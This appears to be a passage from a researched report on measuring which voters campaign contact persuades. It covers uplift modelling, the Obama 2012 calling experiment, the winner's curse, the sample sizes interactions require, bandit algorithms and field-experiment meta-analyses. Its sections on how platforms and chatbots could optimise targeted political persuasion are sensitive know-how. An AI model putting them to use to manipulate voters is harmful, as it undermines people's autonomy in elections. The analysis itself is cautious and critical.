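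The transformed-outcome method replaces each person's answer with a number whose average equals the effect. If a coin toss decided who got a call, the analyst records +2 for each supporter in the called group, −2 for each supporter in the uncalled group and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a sample has 200 similar voters, and 48 of the 100 called and 46 of the 100 uncalled are supporters. The numbers add up to 96 − 92 = 4, and dividing by 200 gives 0.02, the 2-point effect. The analyst can then train any ordinary prediction method on these numbers. If the campaign calls a share e of the sample instead of half, the analyst records 1/e for called supporters and −1/(1 − e) for uncalled supporters.

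The drawback is noise, since the model has to estimate an average of 0.02 from a column of 2s, −2s and 0s. An analyst can reduce the noise by subtracting each person's support score from that person's answer before multiplying. This doesn't change the average, as long as the support score doesn't depend on who got a call.

The X-learner starts with the same two models as the two-model method, but uses each to fill in the other group's missing outcomes. Suppose Carla got a call and supports the candidate, and the model for uncalled voters gives someone like her a 40% chance of support. Her imputed effect is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. For a similar called voter who does not support the candidate, it is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. For an uncalled voter, the analyst subtracts the voter's actual answer from the prediction of the model for called voters. Carla's real effect has to be +1, 0 or −1, but averaging the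 imputed effects of similar people estimates their average effect. If 43 of every 100 called voters like Carla support the candidate, the average is 0.43 × 0.60 − 0.57 × 0.40, or 3 points.

The analyst then fits a new model to the imputed effects of the called voters and another to those of the uncalled voters, and combines their predictions:

score = e × (prediction from uncalled voters) + (1 − e) × (prediction from called voters)

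If the campaign called only a tenth of its sample, the model fitted to called voters gets 90% of the weight. Its imputed effects are more reliable because they depend on predictions learned from the much larger uncalled group.

A causal forest estimates the effect directly. An ordinary decision tree repeatedly splits people by the characteristic that best separates supporters from opponents, while a causal tree uses the split that makes the measured effects in the resulting groups differ most. In the invented electorate from earlier, where a message raises support from 46% to 48%, party registration separates supporters from opponents far better than age does, so an ordinary tree would split voters by party first. But the effect varies more by age. It is +12 points among younger voters and −8 among older ones, compared with 4 points in one party and zero in the other, so a causal tree would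 split them by age.

Some of the differences a tree finds will be due to chance. To guard against this, the analyst uses half of each tree's data to choose the divisions and the other half to measure the effects. A forest consists of thousands of such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Ana's score is the difference in support between called and uncalled voters, with the most weight on those who most often end up in her group.

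No method is best for every experiment. Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2017), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and the Effects of Heterogeneous Treatments*, point out that an analyst would have to know the effects she is trying to estimate to pick the ideal method. They therefore take a weighted average of several methods. They divide the data into ten parts, train each method on nine and predict the answers in the tenth, then repeat this for each part. The methods that predict best get the most weight. In their simulations, this average was more accurate than the methods it combined.

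Each method's weight depends on how well it predicts people's answers, and Grimmer and colleagues argue that methods that predict answers well also tend to estimate effects well. This is less certain in an election, because a method could predict most votes from party registration and still miss a 2-point effect. Grimmer and colleagues treat the patterns they find as hypotheses for further experiments, which is more cautious than using them to build a contact list.

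### Testing a score

A campaign can test whether calls have larger effects on high scorers than on low scorers, but it can't check any one person's score.

To check the scores, the analyst randomly sets aside perhaps a third of the people in the experiment before fitting the model. She fits the model to the rest, then scores the people she set aside and sorts them from highest to lowest score. Because the experiment assigned calls at random, the called and uncalled people in the top fifth are comparable, and the difference in their support is the effect of a call in that fifth. She repeats the comparison for the other fifths.

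Nickerson and Rogers give a hypothetical example of a score that works very well. The average effect of a call is 2 points, but the effect is three times as large among the fifth of voters with the highest scores, and calls lose votes among the fifth with the lowest. The table applies this pattern to 1,000 voters.

| Fifth, by score | Effect of a call (points) | Votes gained | Running total | Running total with calls at random |
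|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 24 | 12 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 24 | 16 |
| Bottom | −2 | −4 | 20 | 20 |

An uplift curve plots the running total against the share of voters called. Here it rises steeply, flattens after three fifths and falls at the end. Random calling gives a straight line from 0 to 20, and a score with no information about effects would also give a straight line, apart from chance variation. Analysts calculate a similar curve, the Qini curve, from raw counts. For the voters above any given rank, it is the number of supporters in the called group minus the number in the uncalled group, after scaling the uncalled group to the same size. The Qini coefficient measures the area between this curve and the straight line. In this example, the running total averages 8 votes per 1,000 above the line.

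The analyst has to test the score on people she left out when fitting the model. On the data used for fitting, even a worthless score will usually produce an impressive curve, because fitting gives high scores to groups in which the called people happened to be more supportive. A second curve for the rule that the score would replace, such as calling people with middling support scores, is also useful, because a score can beat random calling and still be no better than the old rule.

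A test that EMILY's List ran in Missouri in 2010 shows how a campaign can go from an experiment to a contact list without this step. The journalist Sasha Issenberg (2012) reports that the group sent rural independent women either mail attacking the Republican Senate candidate, mail comparing the two candidates, or nothing. In 5,912 interviews afterward, support for the Democrat was 38.3% among women who got the attacks, three points higher than among those who got no mail. Analysts then looked for the women whose support had shifted and found that almost all of them were in one of four income groups, where support had risen by more than 10 points. Support had also shifted more among women in dense areas with many single parents. Within days, EMILY's List could pick out similar women from the voter file.

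The pattern may have been real, but if the interviews were spread evenly, each income group contained only about 500 women from each arm of the experiment, and Issenberg doesn't mention a test of the pattern on new voters. In the same article, Avi Feller, a researcher who had written about political experiments, warns that it is easy to keep searching subgroups, from women and men to cat owners and dog owners, until you find something.

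### The Obama campaign's experiment

More is publicly known about the persuasion score that Obama's 2012 campaign built than about any other. Nickerson helped run the experiment behind the score and describes it in detail in *Persuasion and Persistence*. The campaign wanted to learn whether volunteers could change votes by phone and to collect data for modelling who was persuadable.

The experiment used a representative sample of about 750,000 registered voters in 19 states, all with working landlines and no two sharing a phone number. A computer matched them into pairs on up to 13 traits, including state, age, party registration and support score. One member of each pair was then chosen at random to get a call. Between 23 January and 24 February, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls, a contact rate of 16%.

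The volunteers first asked whom the person supported. They asked people who were certain to vote for Obama to volunteer, and politely ended the call with those who were certain to vote for a Republican. Everyone else heard talking points about the economy and the middle class. The measured effect of a completed call is therefore an average that includes people who never heard the talking points.

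An outside survey firm that didn't know about the experiment began phoning both members of the pair two or three days after each attempt. About 9% responded, which gave 18,557 answers on vote choice.

| Outcome | Assigned a call | Not assigned | Difference (standard error) | Effect among the contacted (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports Obama | 39.3% | 38.0% | 1.3 (0.7) | 3.5 (1.9) |
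| Supports Romney | 42.4% | 44.5% | −2.1 (0.7) | −5.5 (1.9) |
| Obama's share of those choosing either | 48.1% | 46.0% | 2.1 (0.8) | 5.3 (2.1) |

The campaign cared most about the last row, which leaves out the 18% of people who chose neither candidate. Nickerson explains that undecided voters are hard to predict from a voter file, and that people who leave the opponent for "undecided" tend to return. But leaving them out could bias the estimate, because the call itself may have changed who was undecided: Romney lost more support than Obama gained. Counting each undecided person as half a vote for each candidate keeps everyone in the comparison and lowers the effect of assignment from 2.1 points to 1.7.

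The 5.3 points also apply to people who were unusually easy to reach. Volunteers had reached 38% of the survey respondents assigned a call, compared with 16% of everyone they tried. If completed calls worked equally well on people who didn't answer the survey, the average effect across the whole calling list was about 0.8 points.

Six weeks after the calls ended, the campaign ran an automated survey of the people who had answered the first survey, and 2,575 replied. Among them, the estimated effect of a completed call was 6.1 points in the first survey and 5.0 in the second, so about 80% of it remained after 6 to 10 weeks. Both estimates have standard errors of more than 4 points. Nickerson estimates that the 80% figure has a standard error of 31 percentage points, so the result is compatible with anything from a fifth of the effect remaining to all of it.

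In early June, at least 12 weeks after the calls, another survey with 3,354 respondents found no effect. The estimate was −1.2 points among those contacted, with a standard error of 4.1. The persuasion may have worn off completely, but a survey of this size could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

### How the campaign checked its score

The analysts used the results to model which kinds of people had responded to the calls. MIT Technology Review describes the resulting score as a scale from 0 to 10 for how likely a single conversation with a volunteer was to move a voter towards Obama. According to Machine Learning Times' *How uplift modeling helped Obama's campaign*, Porter's team scored every voter in the battleground states. Nickerson writes that the score became the main basis for the campaign's targeting on television, online and in the field.

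He also writes that the campaign validated the model in several ways. He describes only the one he calls the most obvious, which was confirming that people with higher persuasion scores more often answered "undecided" in the campaign's tracking polls.

This check provides some evidence, because a score made of pure noise would be unrelated to people's poll answers, so the score must reflect something about their politics. But being undecided is only a proxy for being persuadable. Some undecided people pay no attention to politics and would forget a volunteer's call by the next day, while someone who leans towards Romney might be open to a good argument. A model that predicted only indecision would easily pass the check, even if calls had the same effect on everyone.

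The test is also an odd choice for this score, because the campaign's preferred outcome measure left out undecided voters, who were so hard to predict. Siegel, in *Team Obama Mastered the Science of Mass Persuasion and Won*, an admiring account based on an interview with the campaign's chief data scientist, stresses that the team set out to predict whose vote would change because of contact, not who was undecided.

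The campaign may well have run better tests. Machine Learning Times mentions "field testing and revisions" before the final models came into use in October 2012. But none of these accounts gives the effect of calls on high and low scorers in data that wasn't used to build the model, which is the comparison that would show whether the score worked. The volunteer experiment was also small for this comparison. Even if all 15,235 people who chose a candidate had been reserved for the test, the estimated effect in each fifth would have had a standard error of about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the average effect.

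Even a successful test on those data would not have shown that the score worked in the setting where it was later used. The model was trained on landline calls from January and February, during the Republican primaries, but in October it was used to guide door knocks, Facebook messages and television advertising. The people it marked as persuadable were those who had shifted in February, and the June survey could no longer detect that shift. Kalla and Broockman (2017) warn campaigns not to be fooled by early data that suggest they can persuade many voters.

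### Practitioners' claims

Siegel, who also wrote the Scientific American article, claims in it that the Obama campaign proved its analytics had convinced more voters than traditional targeting would have. He adds that the models made television advertising 18% more effective, meaning that the same money persuaded 18% more voters, but he presents no data for either claim. According to Machine Learning Times, an optimizer picked the channels and programmes that many high-scoring voters watched. An 18% gain could therefore mean that advertisements reached 18% more high-scoring voters per dollar, which would win more votes only if the scores were accurate.

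Some accounts also exaggerate the experiment's effect and size. Machine Learning Times reports that support for Obama was five points higher in the treatment group than among voters the campaign did not contact. In Nickerson's figures, the two groups differed by 2.1 points, and five points is the estimated effect on people who completed a call. MIT Technology Review reports 500,000 attempted conversations and says the campaign drew the voters from a group it had already identified as persuadable. Nickerson, who is the better source because he was in charge of experiments, describes a representative sample and about 345,000 attempts. The choice of sample matters because the campaign could not have checked its judgment of who was persuadable with a model trained only on voters it had already judged persuadable.

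Nickerson and Rogers were more restrained about how much a score might help. They applied their hypothetical pattern to an electorate the size of Florida's and assumed that the campaign could reach half of the people it targeted. Under those assumptions, the score would add 17,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. That equals 23% of Obama's 2012 winning margin in Florida, so it could matter in a close state, although they invented the pattern and chose it to be generous.

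Campaigns and their allies kept selecting voters this way. Siegel concluded from job advertisements and payments to analytics firms that Hillary Clinton's campaign was using persuasion models in 2016. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million advertising programme in the 2020 presidential election, aimed at 2 million "persuadable" voters with low or moderate levels of political information. It measured the programme's effect on turnout, so it can't be used to tell whether these voters were unusually open to changing their choice of candidate. Today, a campaign that buys scores from a vendor such as TargetSmart could test them by drawing a sample across the whole range of scores, calling a random half, and then surveying both halves. With effects of a point or two, it would need many thousands of answers.

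## How much data individual differences require

A randomized experiment identifies the average effect of a call within any group of voters that a campaign can pick out from its file. But the estimate may be too noisy to use unless the experiment is larger than the campaign can afford.

### Splitting the Obama experiment

In the Obama campaign's 2012 experiment with volunteer phone calls, Nickerson estimated that a completed call raised Obama's share of the vote by 5.3 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points. That estimate used all 15,235 people who chose a candidate. Suppose the campaign had sorted them by persuasion score and estimated the effect separately in each tenth. The standard error grows with the square root of the factor by which the sample shrinks, so for one tenth it is:

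2.1 × √10 ≈ 6.6 points

Comparing the top tenth with the bottom tenth combines the errors of both estimates:

6.6 × √2 ≈ 9.4 points

An experiment's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result when there is a real effect. For 80% power, the usual target, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The two tenths would therefore have to differ by 26 points, five times the average effect of a call. To detect a difference of 5.3 points, the campaign would have needed about 375,000 answers. If people had refused or been undecided at the same rates as in its survey, it would have had to phone about 5 million people.

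### Sixteen times the sample

Statisticians call the difference between a treatment's effects in two groups an interaction. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman uses two facts about a simple experiment to derive a rule of thumb for how hard interactions are to measure.

Suppose half of N participants get the treatment, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 people each, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. To compare the effect in women with the effect in men, the analyst needs four means of N/4 people each, and the standard error of the interaction is 4σ/√N, twice as large. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when a treatment has an effect of 15 in one group and 25 in the other. The ratio of the interaction to its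 standard error is then a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction as reliably as the average effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

An experiment with 80% power to detect the average effect has 10% power to detect such an interaction. The few interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size.

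The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. Gelman later explained (2023) that four times the sample is enough if the effects in the two groups are 10 and 30, and that the interaction is as easy to measure as the average effect if they are 0 and 40. A campaign that expects its calls to work on one half of voters and not at all on the other is assuming this last case. If Obama's calls instead moved half of the voters by 4.0 points and the other half by 6.6, his experiment had about a one in ten chance of finding a significant difference between the halves.

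### Why the best-looking groups disappoint

If Obama's calls had had the same 5.3-point effect in every tenth, the ten estimates would still have differed by chance. With a standard error of 6.6 points, the highest would on average have been about 15.5 points and the lowest about −5. An analyst who treated these differences as real would have told the campaign to prioritize one group and never call another.

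When someone picks the option with the highest estimate, the result will usually be worse than the estimate, because the top option tends to be one whose error was favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse in *The optimizer's curse*, and others call it the winner's curse. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025), the overestimate grows with the noise and with the threshold for selection, and is smaller for treatments with large true effects. Persuasion is prone to large overestimates because its effects are small and its noise is large. The overestimate also grows with the number of groups searched. If all the groups are equally noisy and have the same true effect, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average, and the best of a thousand about 3.2.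 An AI system that searches through every combination of characteristics will therefore find groups with larger estimated effects than a human analyst would, even if the true effect is the same in every group.

*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), a paper about medical trials, warns that a confidence interval will miss the true effect too often if the analyst uses the data to choose a group but calculates the interval as though she had chosen the group in advance.

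In the 2010 mail test that EMILY's List ran in Missouri, the standard error for each income group was about 3 points, assuming the interviews were spread evenly across groups. If the true effect had been 3 points in all four groups, the highest estimate would have averaged about 6 points. One group's estimate was more than 10 points, which suggests that some of the difference between groups was real, but the true effect in that group was probably smaller than the estimate.

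### Shrinkage and fresh data

One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives the standard formula, here applied to groups of voters:

shrunken estimate = (1 − B) × overall average + B × group's estimate

B = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here v is the square of the group's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. If τ were 3 points for Obama's ten groups, B would be 9/(9 + 44), or 0.17, and a group's estimate of 15.5 points would shrink to 7.0.

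If all groups are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the campaign calls the same people but expects smaller effects. The order can change when groups differ in size. A group four times as large would have a B of 0.45, so an estimate of 10 points would shrink only to 7.4, and the campaign should call that group first.

τ is hard to estimate. If the true effects did not vary at all, the variance of the ten estimates would average 44, and if τ were 3 points, it would average 53. But with only ten estimates, chance typically moves this variance up or down by nearly half, so it would be very hard to distinguish the two cases from this experiment. An analyst has to take τ from other experiments, which may have used quite different messages. Mudd and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis is sensitive to such assumptions, and their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage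 separately for each experiment.

Another remedy is to measure the chosen group's effect with held-out data, as in the test of a persuasion score. In cross-fitting, the analyst then swaps the two parts of the data and averages the results, so that everyone's answer contributes to the measurement, but never for a group it helped choose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated tests of competing treatments. Cross-fitting gave the best estimates of the winner's effect when the treatments were similar, while the raw estimate was best when they differed greatly. The raw estimates were the best guide for deciding which treatment to use, because they use all the data. Corrections can keep a campaign from promising too many votes, but they can't identify the most persuadable group.

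A single split of the data can also be lucky. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, therefore repeat the split many times and report the median result. They estimate the average effect in a few large groups sorted by score, because it is much harder to estimate the effect for every combination of characteristics. If the effect varies smoothly with d characteristics, then in the worst case the error shrinks no faster than:

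N^(−p/(2p + d))

where N is the number of people and p measures how smooth the relationship is. For p = 2 and one characteristic, halving the error takes almost 6 times as many people. For 20 characteristics, it takes 4,096 times as many. Halving the error of a simple average takes only four times as many.

Real patterns may be simpler than the worst case. Perhaps only three of the 20 characteristics matter, and machine learning is good at exploiting that kind of structure. Chernozhukov and colleagues accept that such assumptions are sometimes believable but call them untestable. Testing a score in a few large groups doesn't require them, even if the model that produces the score uses hundreds of characteristics.

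### Advertising experiments with millions of people

Large companies have run experiments far bigger than Obama's. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 field experiments in which major US retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on digital advertising. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was still more than 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser that estimated it had broken even could not rule out a 50% loss or a 50% profit. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

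The working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) shows why with a typical campaign. The advertising cost 14 cents per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales was profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. An experiment with 2 million people would probably detect that the ads had some effect, but one with 200,000 would miss the effect about three times in four. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

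These experiments measured only average effects. Measuring how the effect differed between groups of customers would have been harder still.

A 2-point effect on votes is easier to detect than the 35-cent effect on retail sales. A yes-or-no vote in an evenly divided electorate has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so the 2-point effect is about 9 times as large relative to the noise, and an experiment needs about one-seventieth as many people to detect it. But an advertisement that moved votes by only 0.2 points would be about as hard to detect as a profitable retail campaign. The retailers also had sales records for everyone in their experiments, whereas a political campaign must persuade each person to answer a survey.

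Knowing more about people can reduce the noise, because an analyst can subtract the part of each outcome she could have predicted anyway. Lewis and Rao found that past purchases removed up to 40% of the variance in sales. Removing half the variance cuts the standard error by 29%, as much as doubling the sample would. AI might do better with votes. If it could predict 95% of the variation in how people would vote without a message, an experiment would be as precise as one with 20 times as many people and no such predictions. This gain would come from predicting people's votes rather than their persuadability.

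### What a platform could measure

Social media and chatbot companies could include far more people in an experiment than a campaign can. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of a message's estimated effect on a yes-or-no vote if half of the people are randomly assigned to receive it and the electorate is evenly divided.

| People whose vote is measured | All together | In each of 100 groups | In each of 10,000 groups |
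|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.8 | 8 | too few people |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

The top row is about the size of Obama's experiment. In the bottom row, the platform could measure the effect to within a point or two in each of 10,000 groups and would have a good chance of detecting a 4-point difference between any two of them. At this scale, noise would no longer prevent fairly detailed targeting.

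The platform would need to assign the messages at random. Ordinary records of who saw what are no substitute, however many it has. Lewis and Rao give the example of an advertisement that breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference would be 600 times the effect of the advertisement.

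### Learning during the campaign

A platform need not finish an experiment before using the results. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that chooses an action for each person, observes the result, and gradually favours the actions that seem to work best for similar people. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. In a common version called Thompson sampling, the system goes through these steps:

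1. It looks up what it knows about a voter, which is the context.
2. For each message, it has an estimate of how well the message works on such voters and a measure of its uncertainty. It draws a random value from the range of plausible ones.
3. It sends the message with the highest draw.
4. It records a reward, such as whether the voter later expresses support.
5. It updates its estimates and moves on to the next voter.

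Suppose the system estimates that an economy message moves a group by 3 points and a health message by 2, each with a standard error of 1 point. The health message gets the higher draw about 24% of the time, so the system keeps testing it. Once the standard errors fall to a quarter of a point, the system sends the health message to only about one person in 400.

A bandit algorithm sends weak messages less often than an experiment with fixed groups does. But each response is just as noisy, and the system collects little evidence on messages it has mostly stopped sending. It also can't show whether a message works better than sending nothing, unless sending nothing is one of its options.

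*Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combined a bandit with a language model. Each day for 30 days, the bandit chose one of four types of message, such as one stressing the benefits of exercise or one comparing the user with other people. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the message, using what the user had reported about that day. The trial compared this combination with choosing types at random, with the bandit alone, and with having the language model both choose the type and write the message.

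Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 participated actively. They rated messages written by the language model substantially higher than standard ones, but the combination scored about the same as the language model alone. Changes in motivation to exercise were small and noisy. The trial is therefore better evidence that people like personalized messages than that the bandit learned what would change their behavior.

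The formula that Song and colleagues give for their bandit also limits what it could learn about individuals:

expected reward = contribution of the context + contribution of the message type

The context contributes equally to all four message types, so it can't change which type ranks highest. A bandit of this form learns which type works best on average. To learn which works best for whom, it would need a separate term for each combination of context and message type. These terms are interactions, so estimating them requires the larger samples that Gelman describes.

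### Testing a new rule on old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new rule would have worked, using records that a different rule produced. The simplest case is an earlier experiment that assigned messages by tossing a coin. When the probabilities were unequal, the analyst has to give some people more weight:

1. For every person, the system records the message it sent, the result, and the probability with which it chose that message.
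2. The analyst works out which message the new rule would have sent to each person.
3. She keeps the people for whom the two match.
4. She weights each of them by 1 divided by the recorded probability, then divides the weighted number of supporters by the number of people in the original records.

Suppose a system sent the economy message to 80% of voters at random and the health message to the other 20%. A new rule would send the health message to younger voters and the economy message to older ones. Among 1,000 younger voters, 200 got the health message and 102 of those support the candidate. Each of these supporters counts five times, which gives 510. Among 1,000 older voters, 800 got the economy message and 384 of those support the candidate. Each of these supporters counts 1.25 times, which gives 480. The estimated support under the new rule is 990 out of 2,000, or 49.5%.

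A platform could compare thousands of targeting rules in this way without contacting anyone again, though the best-looking rule would be subject to the winner's curse. The estimates become very noisy when the old system rarely did what the new rule recommends. If the old system had sent the health message to only 1% of younger voters, the estimate for them would depend on about ten people, each counted 100 times. If it had never sent them the message, the records would contain no evidence about how they respond to it.

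An AI that writes a new message for every voter faces a serious data problem, because nobody in the records has received that exact message. The analyst has to group messages by type, as Song and colleagues did, or use a model to guess how similar messages would perform. The analyst can then use old records to tell whether a broad style of argument works, but not whether the particular words written for one voter will work.

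### The missing reward

Both methods need a reward for each person, but the ballot is secret, so a campaign never sees how each person voted, the outcome that matters most to it. Platforms rarely ask users what they believe, so an optimizer has to rely on a few survey answers or a proxy such as clicks.

Clicks are plentiful but can be a misleading measure of persuasion. Lewis and Rao describe experiments in which eBay stopped paying for search advertisements that appeared when people searched for its name. Most of the clicks on those advertisements would otherwise have gone to eBay's unpaid search results. An optimizer rewarded for clicks would have scored these advertisements highly, although they mostly reached people who were already on their way to the site. In politics, committed supporters are often the most likely to click on their candidate's message, so an optimizer could easily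 find supporters rather than persuadable voters. A randomized experiment that measured only clicks would not solve this problem even with 100 million people, because it would give a very precise estimate of what makes people click rather than what persuades them.

A chatbot could collect better data by asking people's opinions as it talks to them. With a million answers, a campaign could measure effects to within a point or two in each of 100 groups, a large improvement on what Obama's campaign had. The campaign would still have to ask people who received no message, and people willing to tell a chatbot how they will vote may differ from those who are not.

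Persuasion also fades. Obama's campaign found no remaining effect in a survey at least 12 weeks after its calls. A system that records opinions the next day may favour messages whose effects will have disappeared by election day, but one that waits two months can't use the results until the campaign is nearly over. Analysts who want clear results will tend to measure the early response, because later data can add enough noise to make an effect harder to detect. Lewis and Rao prove that adding another week of sales data does this if that week's effect is less than half the average of the previous weeks. If advertising raises sales by 5% in the first week and 2% in the second, a third week helps only if its effect is above 1.75%.

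The best message may also change during a campaign. An argument about petrol prices may stop working when prices fall, or when the opponent finds a good reply. A system that discards old data to keep up with these changes has less to learn from. If it collects a million answers over ten weeks but uses only those from the last two weeks, it has 200,000 answers, and the standard error in each of 100 groups rises from 1 point to more than 2.

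### Predictions without an experiment

A language model might reduce the amount of data needed by predicting how people will react. It has been trained on a vast amount of writing about why people change their minds, whereas a bandit usually starts without any such information.

*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with data from four earlier studies of health apps. In one, an app had tried five approaches to getting smokers to prepare for quitting, including appeals to authority and no persuasion. The researchers asked language models to imagine a user in a given state, such as wanting to do an activity but having nothing to remind her of it, and to predict how much effort she would make after a particular approach. They used the predictions to train a system that chose an approach for each state, then tested the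 system in a simulation built from real users' behavior.

The predictions were about as good as human raters' predictions and were useful when no real data were available. They were less accurate than real behavioral data, and rewording the question sometimes changed the results considerably. The researchers used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models may well do better.

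These are predictions of conditional averages for very broad groups. The smoking study described each user by three yes-or-no answers, which puts people into only eight groups.

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) came closer to predicting individual reactions. The researchers gave language models online debates about abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, along with a description of someone who had read them, and asked which side that person agreed with afterwards. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time, compared with 40% for human crowdworkers and 33% for random guessing. But GPT-4 was also right 43% of the time when asked for the same people's views before the debate. People's opinions after a debate depend heavily on their opinions before it, so a model can get many answers right by predicting who already agreed. The test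 is therefore closer to measuring a support score than persuadability. GPT-4 is now old, but a newer model could score much higher on the same test just by guessing people's original opinions better.

Predicting a message's average effect is a different skill from predicting who responds to it more. If a model could correctly rank a hundred messages by their average effect on voters, a campaign could run the best one without testing the others, but it would not know whom to send it to. For that, the model has to correctly predict how the effect differs between groups, and checking those differences requires a much larger experiment than checking the averages.

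Even imperfect predictions about groups could save data. A campaign could use them in the shrinkage formula, moving each group's estimate towards the model's prediction for that group instead of towards the overall average. It could also use the model to divide voters into a more persuadable half and a less persuadable half before making any calls. The comparison would avoid the winner's curse because the campaign would not be searching its results for the best group. With calls like Obama's, detecting a 5.3-point difference between the halves would take about 75,000 answers, a fifth as many as detecting the same difference between two tenths of voters. But the halves would probably differ by less than the most and least persuadable tenths, and a smaller difference would take more answers to detect.

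## Average effects of campaign contact in field experiments

The Obama campaign's volunteer calls moved vote choice by about 5 points among people who completed a call, but the campaign made those calls nine months before the election. Experiments in the last two months of a general election have mostly found much smaller effects, often too small to distinguish from zero.

### Combining the experiments

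Kalla and Broockman searched for every public study that credibly estimated how mail, calls, visits or advertising changed Americans' choice of candidate. They found 40, most of them randomized experiments, and combined them in a meta-analysis, which averages estimates from many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Where possible, they used the effect on people who were actually contacted. They ignored effects in subgroups that the original researchers picked after seeing their results, which helps protect the average from the winner's curse.

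For contact within two months of a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. Only two of the 29 estimates were statistically significant, and both came from efforts that would be hard to repeat on a large scale. In one, the candidate knocked on doors, and in the other, a group surveyed voters individually before deciding whom to send mail.

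Most of this precision came from studies of mail and advertising. The eight estimates for calls and visits averaged −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so they were compatible with a gain of a point or more. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a door-to-door canvassing group affiliated with the AFL-CIO labour federation.

### How a placebo canvass works

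Most people don't open the door to a canvasser, which makes visits expensive to study. In most of the new studies, Kalla and Broockman dealt with this by giving the comparison group a visit too:

1. Working America invited voters by mail to take an online survey with dozens of questions on political, social and cultural topics, so that few would connect it with a later visit.
2. It assigned the people who responded at random to a persuasive conversation or a placebo conversation about something else.
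3. Canvassers used the same opening words for everyone, and changed to the assigned script only after confirming who had come to the door.
4. Everyone who had come to the door, in either group, received an invitation to further surveys, with a gift card for answering.
5. The researchers compared the two groups' views of the candidates, adjusting for their answers to the first survey.

The researchers could then compare only the people they had reached, as in Gerber and colleagues' experiment with recycling calls. If one voter in five opens the door, a study without a placebo would need 25 times as many completed surveys to be equally precise.

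In the persuasive conversation, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and which candidate the voter preferred, then described the candidates' records on that issue. So the message already varied in a simple way with the voter's answer.

In randomized experiments measured within two months of the 2016 general election, Working America's attempts to change votes had an average effect of about −0.3 points, with a standard error of 1 point. Poor canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the group's canvassing had clear effects in other cases. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, it raised support for the group's candidate by about 11 points a week later. In North Carolina in 2016, it raised turnout by nearly 2 points, about 43% more than earlier studies of canvassing would predict.

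The table gives the averages from the meta-analysis. The first row includes the new studies that measured effects within two months of the 2016 election.

| Type of contact | Average effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and calls, last two months of a general election | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| Mail, advertising and leaflets, last two months of a general election | 0.28 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
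| Earlier contact in a general election, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| Earlier contact in a general election, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Kalla and Broockman summarize the general-election results as a best estimate of zero, though the intervals include an effect as large as one vote per 60 conversations. However, the 0.58 figure also includes two non-randomized studies from late 2016, in which Working America had already narrowed its list to voters who seemed responsive.

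The evidence is much firmer for ballot measures than for primaries. Kalla and Broockman call it clear for both, but the interval for primaries includes zero, and the average effect there depends partly on three very large and imprecise estimates from one local race. Research on television supports their view of primaries. Bird and Peress found that advertisements in the presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016 improved the favourability and vote share of the candidates who ran them.

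### Early effects that fade

In late August and early September 2016, Working America's canvassers talked to Ohio voters about that year's Senate race. Support for the Democratic candidate was 5.9 points higher among people who had the persuasive conversation than among those who had a placebo conversation. When researchers surveyed the same people again close to election day, they found no difference. Working America kept canvassing from late September until the election, but this later contact had no measurable effect on the Senate race, even at first.

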